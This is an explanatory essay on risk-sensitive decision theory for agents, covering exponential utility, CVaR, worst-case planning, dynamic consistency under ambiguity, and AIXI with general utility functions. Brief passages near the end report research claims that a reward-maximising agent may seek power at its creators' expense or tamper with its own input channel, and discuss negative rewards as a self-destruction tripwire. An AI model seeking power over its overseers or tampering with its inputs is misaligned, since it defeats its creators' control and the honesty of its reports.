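An objective that is continuous and satisfies independence must rank returns by the expected value of some utility function f. Translation adds the requirement that if a fair coin toss between 0 and h is as good as some sure amount, the two must remain equally good when the agent already has x, for any x. Marthe and colleagues differentiate this condition twice and get f″(x) = k · f′(x), where k is a constant. The solutions are straight lines when k is zero and exponentials otherwise, so the agent's aversion to a given gamble can't change as it gets richer.

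Exponential utility has this property because exp(λ(c + R)) equals exp(λc) · exp(λR). Reward already collected multiplies every option by the same factor. The resulting recursion, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson published in 1972, looks much like Bellman's:

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/λ) · log Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(λ · max Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′))

CVaR satisfies translation but not independence. Suppose the agent first flips a fair coin. On tails it gets 100, and on heads it chooses between the safe 40 and the gamble with a 90% chance of 100. Let α be 10%.

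| Choice on heads | CVaR after heads | CVaR before the toss | Value at risk after heads | Value at risk before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Gamble | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Once the coin has landed heads, the chance of a loss is 10%, so losses make up the entire worst tenth of outcomes. Before the toss, the chance of a loss is only 5%, so half of the worst tenth is wins. The best plan is therefore to gamble if the coin lands heads, but dynamic programming evaluates the heads branch alone and picks the safe action. Value at risk fails in the same way. The theorem doesn't cover it because it isn't continuous, but the independence requirement still rules it out.

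Other objectives satisfy independence but fail translation. An agent whose utility is the square root of its total return prefers a sure 40 to a 60% chance of 100 if it has nothing, but prefers the gamble if it already has 100. An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching a target of 100 gambles if it has nothing, because 40 would fall short, but takes the sure 40 if it already has 60, because that guarantees reaching the target.

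### The worst outcome has its own recursion

An agent can also plan backwards for the worst outcome. Let Wₜ(s) be the highest return that the agent can guarantee from state s at step t:

Wₜ(s) = max over a, of min over possible s′, of [r(s, a, s′) + Wₜ₊₁(s′)]

This works because a reward already in hand raises every worst outcome by the same amount, and because the worst outcome overall is just the lowest of the worst outcomes in the separate branches. Raising the minimum in one branch can leave the overall minimum where it was, but can't lower it. (Marthe and colleagues state independence in a stricter form, which the minimum violates, but their proof only needs preferences not to reverse.)

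The 2023 theorem doesn't cover this objective because the objective isn't continuous. Moving a one-in-a-billion chance from a return of 40 to a return of 0 hardly changes the distribution, but it lowers the minimum from 40 to 0.

Heger's *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994) gives dynamic programming algorithms for the worst case and a learning rule, Q̂-learning, for agents that don't know the model. After each step, the agent compares its current estimate for the action it took with the reward it received plus the discounted estimate of what follows, and keeps the lower of the two. An action's estimate can therefore never rise, even if the action turns out well many times after one bad outcome.

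Grand-Clément describes a related result that puts the average and the worst case side by side. Under fairly general assumptions, if an objective depends only on the distribution of the return and supports this kind of recursion, it must be an exponential utility or one of its limits. Suppose it must also be coherent, a set of conditions that includes doubling the value when every return doubles. That leaves only the expected return and the worst outcome. (For uncertainty about the model itself, *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds a similarly short list: the mean, the worst case and the best case.)

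The worst outcome can be a poor objective even when it is easy to compute. In 2003 Chris Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a cliff world, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off an edge and chance affects what happens. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate. García and Fernández report that the method's extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. This is probably because, when any move can go wrong, nearly every route to the goal could end in a fall, so the agent has little reason to set out.

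Gaskett also tried a compromise in which the agent's estimates blend the values of its best and worst next actions. With equal weights, it was about as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, although it did sometimes reach the goal. Heger had proposed softening the criterion differently, by ignoring returns below a cutoff if their total probability is less than α. This is essentially a quantile, so the exact recursion no longer holds. Mihatsch and Neuneier's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

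Exponential utility can be almost as cautious. In a finite problem, a sufficiently negative λ always produces a policy that maximises the worst outcome, and λ may not have to be very extreme. If the gamble's chance of losing were one in a billion, an agent with λ = −0.52 would still take the sure 40. The magnitude of λ needed to refuse the gamble grows only with the logarithm of the odds against losing, so a designer who multiplies λ by ten as a precaution may get something close to a worst-case agent.

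### Planning for the other attitudes

The theorem is about planning with the original states, and an agent can often get around it by remembering more. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between an action that pays 0 and one that pays 1. Suppose its objective is the mean return minus three times the variance. Always taking the 1 scores 0.75, because the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. Taking whichever reward it didn't get the first time scores 1, because the total is always 1. The agent can follow this policy only if it remembers the first reward.

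Adding the total collected so far to the state is enough for many objectives. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves that for risk measures on the total cost, an optimal policy needs only the current state and the accumulated cost. For a square-root utility the method is simple, since the agent can apply the utility function to the total at the end. CVaR needs an extra search, based on a standard identity:

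CVaR(R) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − R, 0)] / α }

Here b is a target, and the agent incurs a penalty for falling short of it. Once b is fixed, the agent is maximising the expected utility of its total, so it can plan backwards and then repeat the calculation for other values of b. In the coin-toss example the best target is 100. The safe action always falls short of it by 60, while the gamble falls short by 10 on average, so the agent correctly gambles on heads.

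The amount of computation depends on how many different totals are possible. If every reward is 0 or 1, there are 71 possible totals after 70 steps. But if two rewards are possible at each step and every sequence gives a different total, there are over a trillion possible totals after 40 steps. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues consider the general method intractable for all but very simple problems.

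Another option is to keep the original states and change the objective. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making under Risk* (2026) distinguishes criteria that apply a risk measure once, to the total return, from "nested" ones that apply it again at every step. Backward planning works for nested criteria by construction, but their values can be strange. In the coin-toss example, gambling on heads gives a 5% chance of 0 and a 95% chance of 100. Nested CVaR values this plan at 0, because it first values the heads branch at 0 and then takes the worst tenth of the coin toss. It would value a single draw with the same chances at 50.

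Mortensen and Talebi (2026) defend nested criteria in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*. They point out that an agent concerned only with the risk of its total return may be willing to enter very dangerous states if it is unlikely to reach them. A nested criterion discourages this at every step. Whether that is sensible or overcautious depends on the application.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues take a third approach, using exponential utility to find good policies for other goals. For any negative λ, the probability that the return is at or below a threshold T is at most exp(−λT) · E[exp(λR)]. A policy that does well on exponential utility therefore has a limited chance of a very bad return, but it's not obvious which λ to use. They compute the optimal policy for every λ in a range, score each policy on the real goal, and keep the best.

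This is feasible because a small change in λ usually leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The range of λ splits into a finite number of intervals, each with its own policy. The algorithm uses the gap between the best and second-best actions to calculate how far it can move λ before the policy might change, then jumps that far. It has to take small steps near the values of λ where the policy changes. In one test, it needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than an evenly spaced grid.

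They tried the method on a shop that holds up to ten items and orders stock for ten periods, with random demand. There were 20 policies to choose from. The table gives the chances, per million, that the return is at most a quarter and at most half of the best achievable average.

| Policy | At or below a quarter | At or below a half |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 20 exponential-utility policies | 13 | 3,260 |
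| Highest expected return | 111 | 5,730 |
| Nested threshold criterion | 1,540 | 1,000,000 |
| True optimum, which tracks reward collected | 0.6 | 785 |

The method is much better at avoiding very bad results than maximising expected return, but its chance of one is still about 20 times the minimum possible. Much of that gap arises because the method does not track the total reward so far, which varies a lot in this problem. The gap can be negligible in problems where rewards are rare. For CVaR at α = 5%, the method scored 32.5, against 31.5 for the policy with the highest expected return and 30.0 for the nested criterion.

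### Discounting and endless problems

Discounting causes a problem even for exponential utility, because it makes the agent's risk aversion fade over time. A reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ in the total, so an agent planning from that step has to use γᵗλ in place of λ. With γ = 0.9 and λ = −0.06, the agent values the 90% gamble at 38.0 now and takes the sure 40. One step later, the effective λ is −0.054, so the agent values the same gamble at 41.9 and accepts it.

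An agent can still plan backwards by changing λ at each step, but the best action in a state then depends on the time step. If there is no final step, the plan could be an endless list of different instructions. An agent that maximizes the expected return or the worst outcome doesn't have this problem, because multiplying every future return by γ doesn't change which option has the higher average or the higher minimum.

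Dropping the discount can be worse, because expected utility may then fail to rank the agent's options. Liu and Koenig (2005), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, give an example in which an agent can try to reach a goal by either of two methods, which cost 1 and 2 per attempt. Each attempt succeeds with probability one half. The agent's utility is −(½)ʷ, where w is the total reward (the negative of the total cost), so each extra unit of cost doubles the loss of utility. With the first method, needing t attempts has probability (½)ᵗ and utility −2ᵗ. Each possible number of attempts therefore contributes −1 to the expected utility, and the sum is minus infinity. The second method's expected utility is also minus infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first. An agent that minimised expected cost would choose the first, since the expected costs are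 2 and 4.

Mortensen and Talebi keep the discount and apply exponential utility at each step, which restores a policy that doesn't change over time. But if the agent has to estimate the model from samples, the number it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with |λ|/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, their lower bound includes a factor of about 22,000 at |λ| = 0.1 and 485 million at |λ| = 0.2. For expected return, the number of samples grows only with the cube of 1/(1 − γ).

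### Can the reward itself make an agent risk-averse?

Most reinforcement-learning agents maximise an expected sum of rewards. If a designer could write a risk-averse goal as a different reward, standard planning methods would work unchanged. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture any goal, so such a reward should exist.

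Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what the hypothesis requires. If preferences over histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they can be represented by a utility function u, and the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in u. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. With a square-root utility, for example, the first 100 units bring a reward of 10 and the next 100 bring about 4.1. But the reward for a step depends on everything that came before it, so the agent again has to keep track of its total.

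A Markov reward depends only on the latest action and observation. For such a reward to exist, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which amounts to

u(step, then history h) = r(step) + γ(step) · u(h)

The discount γ can differ from step to step, but has to lie between 0 and 1. Exponential utility fits this form. Take u = 1 − exp(λR), with λ negative. If a step pays r, then

1 − exp(λ(r + R)) = [1 − exp(λr)] + exp(λr) · [1 − exp(λR)]

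The new reward is 1 − exp(λr) and the new discount is exp(λr). This is an ordinary discounted problem as long as r is never negative. A cost raises the discount above 1, which is what goes wrong in Liu and Koenig's example. Each failed attempt there has a cost of 1, which doubles the weight on the future and exactly cancels the one-half chance of having to continue.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, with the original states and a fixed discount, no Markov reward can express a risk-averse transformation of the return, such as one that ranks a sure 5 above an even chance of 11 or nothing. This doesn't contradict the result of Bowling and colleagues, who let the discount vary.

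Skalse and Abate also require the reward to rank every policy correctly. If it only has to make one particular policy optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in a given state, the designer can reward those actions, but would have to know the best policy already. Ranking the policies correctly matters more when the agent is unlikely to find the best one and has to choose among imperfect alternatives. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether one exists for a particular task.

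If an agent ranks gambles by CVaR or by their worst outcome, no reward can reproduce all its preferences, even one that depends on the entire history. An expected sum of rewards always satisfies the stricter form of independence: if one distribution is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same third distribution. Under CVaR, mixing can reverse the order, and under the worst outcome it can turn a preference into a tie. Skalse and Abate find a similar limit for an agent that maximises the lowest of its expected returns under several reward functions. No single Markov reward ranks policies that way unless the same reward function gives the lowest return under every policy.

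## Does a worst-case agent keep to its own plans and seek information?

An agent is dynamically consistent if it still prefers its original plan after learning something new. An expected-utility agent that updates by Bayes' rule is always dynamically consistent. A worst-model agent may instead abandon its plan after learning something it knew it might learn. If it foresees this, it may even accept a loss to avoid the information.

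### The urn reversal

In a version of Ellsberg's urn, there are 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent chooses between two tickets that pay 1 if they win and 0 otherwise. One wins on black or yellow, the other on red or yellow. The agent's credal set has a model for every possible number of black balls.

As with Ellsberg's original bets, the agent chooses "black or yellow", which guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, over "red or yellow", which guarantees only 1/3.

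It then hears that the ball isn't yellow, and updates every model by Bayes' rule. If there are b black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The agent's ticket can now win only on black, and there may be no black balls, so its guarantee falls to 0. The other ticket can now win only on red and still guarantees 1/3, so the agent wants to switch.

| Ticket | Guarantee before the news | Guarantee after "not yellow" |
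|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An expected-utility agent wouldn't switch. It obeys the sure-thing principle, so its choice never depended on the payoff on yellow, where both tickets win. The worst-model agent violates that principle. If both tickets lost on yellow, it would prefer the one that wins on red even before the news. Its preference between red and black therefore depends on a payoff that the news has made impossible.

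Other rules that depart from expected utility have the same problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that agents who don't maximise expected utility will be either inconsistent or non-consequentialist over time. A consequentialist agent here considers only what can still happen when it decides. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Siniscalchi, 2009) describes a choice of two from three properties: consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and full freedom in how the agent treats unknown probabilities.

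The worst-outcome objective doesn't produce such reversals. Each ticket could lose both before and after the news, so the agent is indifferent between them throughout. More generally, a plan that makes the worst outcome as good as possible in every branch is also best at the start, which is why backward planning works for this objective. Reversals arise for credal sets between a single distribution and the set of all distributions.

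### What free information is worth

The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that free information never lowers the value of an expected-utility maximiser's decision. Let e be the news and a the action:

Σ P(e) · max E[u | a, e] ≥ max Σ P(e) · E[u | a, e]

Both maximums are over actions. The agent picks the best action for each piece of news on the left side, and a single action in advance on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could ignore the news and take that same action. The theorem assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and that hearing the news has no other effect.

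Suppose an agent with equal credence in H and L can watch someone else play the earlier gamble once before choosing between it and the safe 40. The other player wins with probability 0.6. After a win, the agent takes the gamble, which now has an expected value of 75. After a loss, it takes the safe 40. Watching first therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 40 = 61, compared with 60 for gambling straight away, so watching is worth 1.

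In the urn example, the worst-model agent has a better guarantee if it isn't told whether the ball is yellow. If it knows it will be told and can't commit to a ticket in advance, it can predict that it will switch to "red or yellow" on hearing "not yellow". Both tickets win if the ball is yellow, so its prospects at the start are those of "red or yellow", which guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning. Without the news it would keep "black or yellow", which guarantees a 2/3 chance, so it would give up as much as a third of the prize to avoid being told.

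Siniscalchi objects to calling this an aversion to information, because avoiding the news also lets the agent commit to its plan, and it is paying for that commitment. If it could bind itself to any plan, including one that ignores the news, free information could never lower its guarantee. His variation on the urn separates the value of information from the value of commitment. Suppose the agent chooses between a ticket that wins on red or yellow and a ticket that wins only on black. Without news, its best guarantee is 1/3. If it first learns whether the ball is yellow, it can plan to take the "red or yellow" ticket if the ball is yellow and the black ticket if it isn't. This plan wins on black or yellow, which raises the guarantee to 2/3, so the information is worth a third of the prize. But an agent that can't bind itself will choose the "red or yellow" ticket even on hearing "not yellow",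 so its guarantee stays at 1/3 and the information is worth nothing to it.

A worst-case agent can also undervalue information without reversing its plans. Halpern and Leung's delivery robot gains or loses 10,000 if it carries on and gets 0 if it turns back. A Bayesian robot that considers the gain and the loss equally likely would give up to 5,000 for a reliable check. A maximin robot wouldn't give even 1, because turning back guarantees 0 and checking would guarantee only −1. A minimax-regret robot would check even in the original example, where checking reduces the payoff by 4,999. Checking limits its regret to 4,999, while carrying on or turning back could leave it with a regret of 10,000.

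Even when information is free, updating every model separately may teach the agent very little. Halpern and Leung imagine a passer-by telling the robot that the first 990 of its 1,000 cupcakes are intact. Under the model with ten broken cupcakes, the last ten must now all be broken, but that model stays in the set and counts as much as before. They propose weighting each model by the probability it gave to what the robot was told, divided by the highest probability any model gave it. The ten-broken model's weight would be about 0.39 if the robot heard that the first 100 cupcakes were intact, and less than one in a billion billion if it heard that the first 990 were. This works if a stable process generates the observations, but not if, say, someone tosses a different coin each time.

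### Dilation

The agent knows that the chance of drawing red from the urn is exactly 1/3, but learning that the ball is not yellow widens this to a range from 1/3 to 1. Philosophers and statisticians call such widening dilation. In its strict form, the range widens whatever the agent learns.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. The agent is then told whether the two "match", meaning heads with black or tails with white. If they match, the coin is heads exactly when the ball is black, so the chance of heads equals the unknown chance of black, and if they don't match, it equals the chance of white. Either way, the agent's probability of heads changes from exactly ½ to a range from 0 to 1.

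A Bayesian also revises its credence in heads, unless it thinks black and white equally likely. But if "match" raises the credence, "no match" lowers it, and the average stays at ½. The worst-model agent uses one model to evaluate heads after "match" and a different one after "no match", even though no single model gives heads a probability below ½ in both cases.

This makes the agent easy to exploit if it doesn't think ahead. It would pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, then sell it for 0.1 after either announcement. Hill notes that dilation arguments, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman developed in 1993, are closely related to the arguments about inconsistent decisions.

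A series of trades like this, each acceptable when offered but certain to leave the agent worse off, is a money pump. The three-colour urn also allows one. An agent with the "red or yellow" ticket pays 0.01 to swap it for "black or yellow". If it then hears "not yellow", it pays another 0.01 to swap back, which leaves it with its original ticket and 0.02 less. If the ball is yellow, both tickets win, so the agent has lost 0.01 by swapping. An agent can avoid this in three main ways.

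### Restricting the credal set

*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) shows which credal sets prevent reversals. If the agent has worst-model preferences at every point, and no model rules out any of the possible news, its preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when it updates every model by Bayes' rule and the set is rectangular. A set is rectangular for some expected news if combining one model's probabilities for the news with probabilities for what follows, taken from any model in the set for each piece of news, always gives a model already in the set. Rectangularity also makes it easier to compute a plan for the worst model.

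The urn's set isn't rectangular. If there are no black balls, the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3. If there are 60, the chance of red given "not yellow" is 1/3. Multiplying these two chances gives red a chance of 1/9, which would mean 10 red balls, but the agent knows there are 30.

The agent can become consistent by adding the missing combinations to its set of probabilities, but it then gives up its original preference. In the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, the chance of red runs from 1/9 to 1. At the start, "black or yellow" now has a worst-case expected payoff of 0 and "red or yellow" has one of 1/3, so the agent takes "red or yellow" and keeps it.

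The preference also reverses with a less extreme set. Epstein and Schneider work through a version that amounts to between 15 and 45 black balls. The original guarantees are 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/2 for "red or yellow", but in the enlarged set they are 4/9 and 1/2. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic here. They consider it natural when the uncertainty is about each next step, as in a random walk where the chance of moving up lies somewhere in a fixed range at every step. Any combination of chances from that range is then already a model in the set. They also distinguish the enlarged set from the models that the agent considers possible, since the enlarged set partly reflects the agent's reasoning about its future choices.

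Another drawback is that the set depends on what the agent expects to learn. The original urn set is already rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is red. In the coin example, the enlarged set allows any chance of heads from 0 to 1, so an agent that knows the coin is fair would pay nothing for a ticket on heads, just because it will hear whether the coin and the ball match. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) gives another example in which expected news increases the ambiguity the agent perceives.

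Money pumps fail against this agent as long as it receives only the kinds of news it has prepared for, but unexpected news can bring the reversals back. If the agent builds a new set each time its expectations change, it will still pay up to a third of the prize to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow, because its best guarantee falls from 2/3 with the original set to 1/3 with the enlarged one.

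### Choosing a policy once

The worst-model objective ranks entire policies, so an agent can choose a policy at the start and follow it regardless of what the agent learns. In the urn example, the agent bets on "black or yellow" and keeps that bet after hearing "not yellow". It has no reason to avoid free information.

No money pump can give this agent a sure loss, as long as its models allow for the offers it will receive. A policy that leaves the agent worse off than another policy would, by at least some fixed amount in every possible case, has a lower expected utility in every model. Its guarantee is therefore also lower, so the agent would not choose it.

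But its choices then depend on things that can no longer happen. *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) illustrates this with a sunk cost. Suppose the agent can pay a fee before the draw to receive the prize if the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent learns this and bets on red or black. Paying the fee and planning to bet on black guarantees 2/3 minus the fee, while not paying and planning to bet on red guarantees 1/3. At a fee of 0.30, the agent pays and later bets on black. At 0.35, it doesn't pay and later bets on red. By the time it bets, the fee is settled and yellow is impossible, so the two decisions look identical.

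Siniscalchi replies that the fee isn't important, since it only determines which plan is best at the start. He is more troubled that this approach achieves consistency by letting the same news about the same urn lead to different beliefs. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed updating rules that discard whichever models would make the agent abandon its plan. After paying the 0.30 fee and hearing "not yellow", the agent would discard every model with fewer than 15 black balls. If it hadn't paid, it would keep them all.

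An agent can avoid distorting its beliefs by following the policy it chose at the start, but then it must plan for every possible history in advance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that a Bayesian can wait and work out the best action only for the situation that arises, which may be exponentially simpler. The infra-Bayesian update is an alternative to following a fixed policy, and it carries the payoffs from excluded branches along with the agent's beliefs.

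### Planning around later choices

The remaining response is for the agent to accept that its preferences will change and choose the best plan that it will actually follow. Economists call such an agent sophisticated. In the urn example, it refuses to pay for the first swap because it knows it would swap back.

Its weakness is that it will pay to avoid information. Someone who threatens to announce whether the ball is yellow can charge it nearly a third of the prize to keep quiet. Whatever the ball's colour, the agent ends up poorer by that fee than if it had listened and kept its ticket. Whether this counts as a successful money pump depends on whether keeping the ticket was a real option. The agent could physically have kept it after the announcement, but correctly predicted that it wouldn't. If only plans the agent would follow count as options, paying was the best one available.

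That defence is weaker when the agent doesn't foresee every demand. After it has paid one informant, a second could make the same threat. The first payment lowers the value of both options equally, so the agent would pay again.

### Do these costs count against ambiguity aversion?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the agent wouldn't regret it after someone explained what it involves. People who make Ellsberg's choices may feel comfortable with them at first, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect them to be embarrassed by paying to avoid information or letting sunk costs affect their decisions. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, since reasoning won't remove the craving, but they argue that an agent can replace its model of uncertainty because it constructed that model itself.

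They also argue that a credal set shouldn't be called "beliefs". Beliefs should change only in response to facts, and acting on the updated beliefs should carry out the original plan. Expected utility meets both conditions, but an agent that makes Ellsberg's choices has to give up at least one. They suggest that people make these choices out of a misapplied habit of caution. Outside the laboratory, caution makes sense because whoever offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can influence them.

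Siniscalchi replies that the agent may already have reflected on its preferences and decided to keep them. In that case, he argues, criticising it for inconsistency only expresses the critic's own taste for consistency. He also doubts that a misapplied habit could explain results from so many experiments, some of which tried to control for it. His first point is a reasonable defence of a person with settled preferences, but it is less help to a designer, who still has to decide which preferences to give the agent. The designer can, however, give the agent the ability to commit to a plan, which removes its reason to avoid information.

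Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, argues that many of the criticisms don't apply to several newer models of ambiguity. But these models may still face the trade-off. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, study the rule that averages a curved function of the expected utility under each probability model. They find that this rule can be both consistent and consequentialist only under a condition similar to rectangularity.

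Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position between the two sides. He argues that if ambiguity aversion is rational, its difficulties over time may be real ones that people have to get used to. His own proposal starts from incomplete preferences, where an agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every model. In the urn, such an agent has no preference to reverse, because black is more likely than red under some models and less likely under others, both before and after the news. To choose between such options, Nehring's agent also considers which other options are available. Without such a rule, the agent could swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow" and then swap back at a small loss, since neither trade goes against its preferences.

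Hill argues that any weakness in decisions over time has to be weighed against the advantages of credal sets in representing limited evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede part of this in their *Rejoinder* (2009). They credit the pioneers of these models with exposing real gaps in the Bayesian method, which doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. Dynamic consistency doesn't fill those gaps. A Bayesian agent that is certain, for no reason, that the urn contains no black balls will still keep to its plans and never pay to avoid information.

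## Which utility functions can a universal Bayesian agent be given?

Consistency alone does not determine a Bayesian agent's prior. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses a prior that covers every environment a program can simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. In its standard form, it maximises expected return. Giving it another utility function requires care, because some of its models are programs that stop making predictions partway through, and the agent must assign a value to whatever follows.

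### How AIXI is defined

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which is an observation together with a reward. Its beliefs are the mixture

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts | actions)

The sum runs over environments ν, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer than another's starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected return under ξ.

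The list contains every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that rise towards the right number without showing how close they are. Suppose an environment is a program that generates percepts from coin flips. We can estimate the probability of a percept by running the program on more and more sequences of flips, for longer and longer, and adding up the probabilities of the sequences that have produced it. The estimate never falls, but it may still rise, because runs that have produced nothing so far may yet produce the percept.

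*From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected return, averaged over these environments with these weights. Another agent may do better in any particular environment. The weights depend on the programming language. Theorists often ignore this because any universal language can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, but it can matter in practice.

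*On the Computability of AIXI* proves by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI's policy. If such a program existed, an environment could run it alongside the agent. The environment would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what the program prescribed, and 1 at every step after the first departure. That environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight w, which never falls while the environment's predictions keep coming true. AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own actions, so its expected return approaches 0 and eventually falls below w. But departing would have an expected return of at least w (on a scale where a reward of 1 forever has a return of 1), so AIXI would depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

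AIXI isn't computable, so its list of models doesn't include AIXI itself, and it can't represent a world that contains another AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* mentions a recent extension of the theory that allows for such worlds.

### Utility instead of reward

Wyeth and Hutter keep AIXI's beliefs but replace the return with a utility for the whole history. They require this utility to be continuous, meaning that the first n steps of an endless history determine its utility to within a margin that shrinks to zero as n grows. A best policy then always exists.

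Discounted return meets this condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, all rewards after the first 100 steps together add less than 0.0003 to the return.

The earlier example without discounting, where first acting at step t gives utility 1 − 1/t, doesn't meet this condition. An agent that never acts gets 0, but after any number of idle steps it could still act later and get almost 1. So the first n steps of the idle history don't determine its utility, even approximately, however large n is. This is also why the agent has no best policy.

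Some natural goals fail the same test. If an agent only wants to have visited a certain place at least once, a history in which it never arrives has utility 0, even though it could have arrived after any delay. The agent may still have a best policy, but not if waiting longer always improves its chance of arriving. Making an arrival at step t worth 0.99ᵗ restores continuity but also makes the agent impatient.

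One motive for general utilities is safety. Wyeth and Hutter note that an agent that maximises a reward signal may seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they choose, so it would be useful to specify the goal itself. But a history contains only the agent's actions and percepts. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (Alex Mennen, 2012) points out that an agent whose utility depends on its inputs would, given the chance, tamper with its input channel so that it observed only good things. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) compares such a utility to caring about how one perceives one's family and friends instead of about the people themselves. Wyeth does not claim to have solved this problem, and in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, he doubts that it is easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful.

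### When a model stops predicting

A program can print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs, because that would solve the halting problem, so AIXI's list has to include them. Their probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one, which makes them semimeasures instead of ordinary probability distributions. The missing probability is the semimeasure loss:

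loss after history h and action a = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

The sum runs over the possible next percepts e.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this loss as the agent's chance of dying. An agent that receives no percept can't act again, because its policy needs the latest percept as an input. They prove that the agent assigns death the same value as entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

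Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows the effect. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives the reward. A reward at step t counts for 2⁻ᵗ of its face value. The two simplest policies are then worth

always action 1: ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1

always action 2: 2 × (½·½ + ¼·¼ + ⅛·⅛ + …) = ⅔

Each term in the second sum is the discount multiplied by the chance of having survived that long. The agent prefers the safe policy.

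That preference depends on where the designer puts zero. Adding the same amount to every reward normally makes no difference to an agent that never stops receiving rewards. But death always gives 0, even when the other rewards change. If both rewards here fall by 1, the safe policy is worth 0 and the risky one is worth ⅓, so the agent takes the risk. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and another action has some value. If all rewards are negative, the agent chooses certain death whenever it can.

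They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

An agent that doesn't know its environment has the further problem that it can never observe its own death. Every risky environment has a safe twin, whose probabilities are the same but scaled up to add to one. Whenever the agent survives a risk, its credence shifts towards the twin. Suppose it considers the perilous environment twice as likely as the twin, where action 2 is harmless. Always taking action 2 is then worth ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × 2, or about 1.11, so the agent takes action 2. If it survives four times, the odds it gives the perilous environment fall from 2:1 to 1:8, although the next attempt is just as dangerous as the first.

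If the odds had started at 9 to 1, the agent would have taken only action 1. It would have faced no danger and learned nothing about action 2, so the odds would have stayed at 9 to 1. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it takes, goes to zero over time even in a risky environment. AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it.

### Ignorance about what follows

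A program can stop printing for reasons unrelated to the agent's survival. It might predict the first thousand percepts very well and then get stuck in a loop. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. They propose treating the loss as total ignorance about what comes next.

On this reading, a semimeasure represents a credal set called its core, which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. If a semimeasure gives a good percept a probability of 0.5 and a bad one 0.3, and leaves 0.2 unassigned, the distributions in its core give the good percept probabilities from 0.5 to 0.7.

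To value a policy under such a model, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

∮ u dν = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity

For an ordinary probability distribution, this formula gives the expected utility by adding up the probability that utility reaches each level b. For a semimeasure, unassigned probability counts towards a level only if every possible continuation reaches that level.

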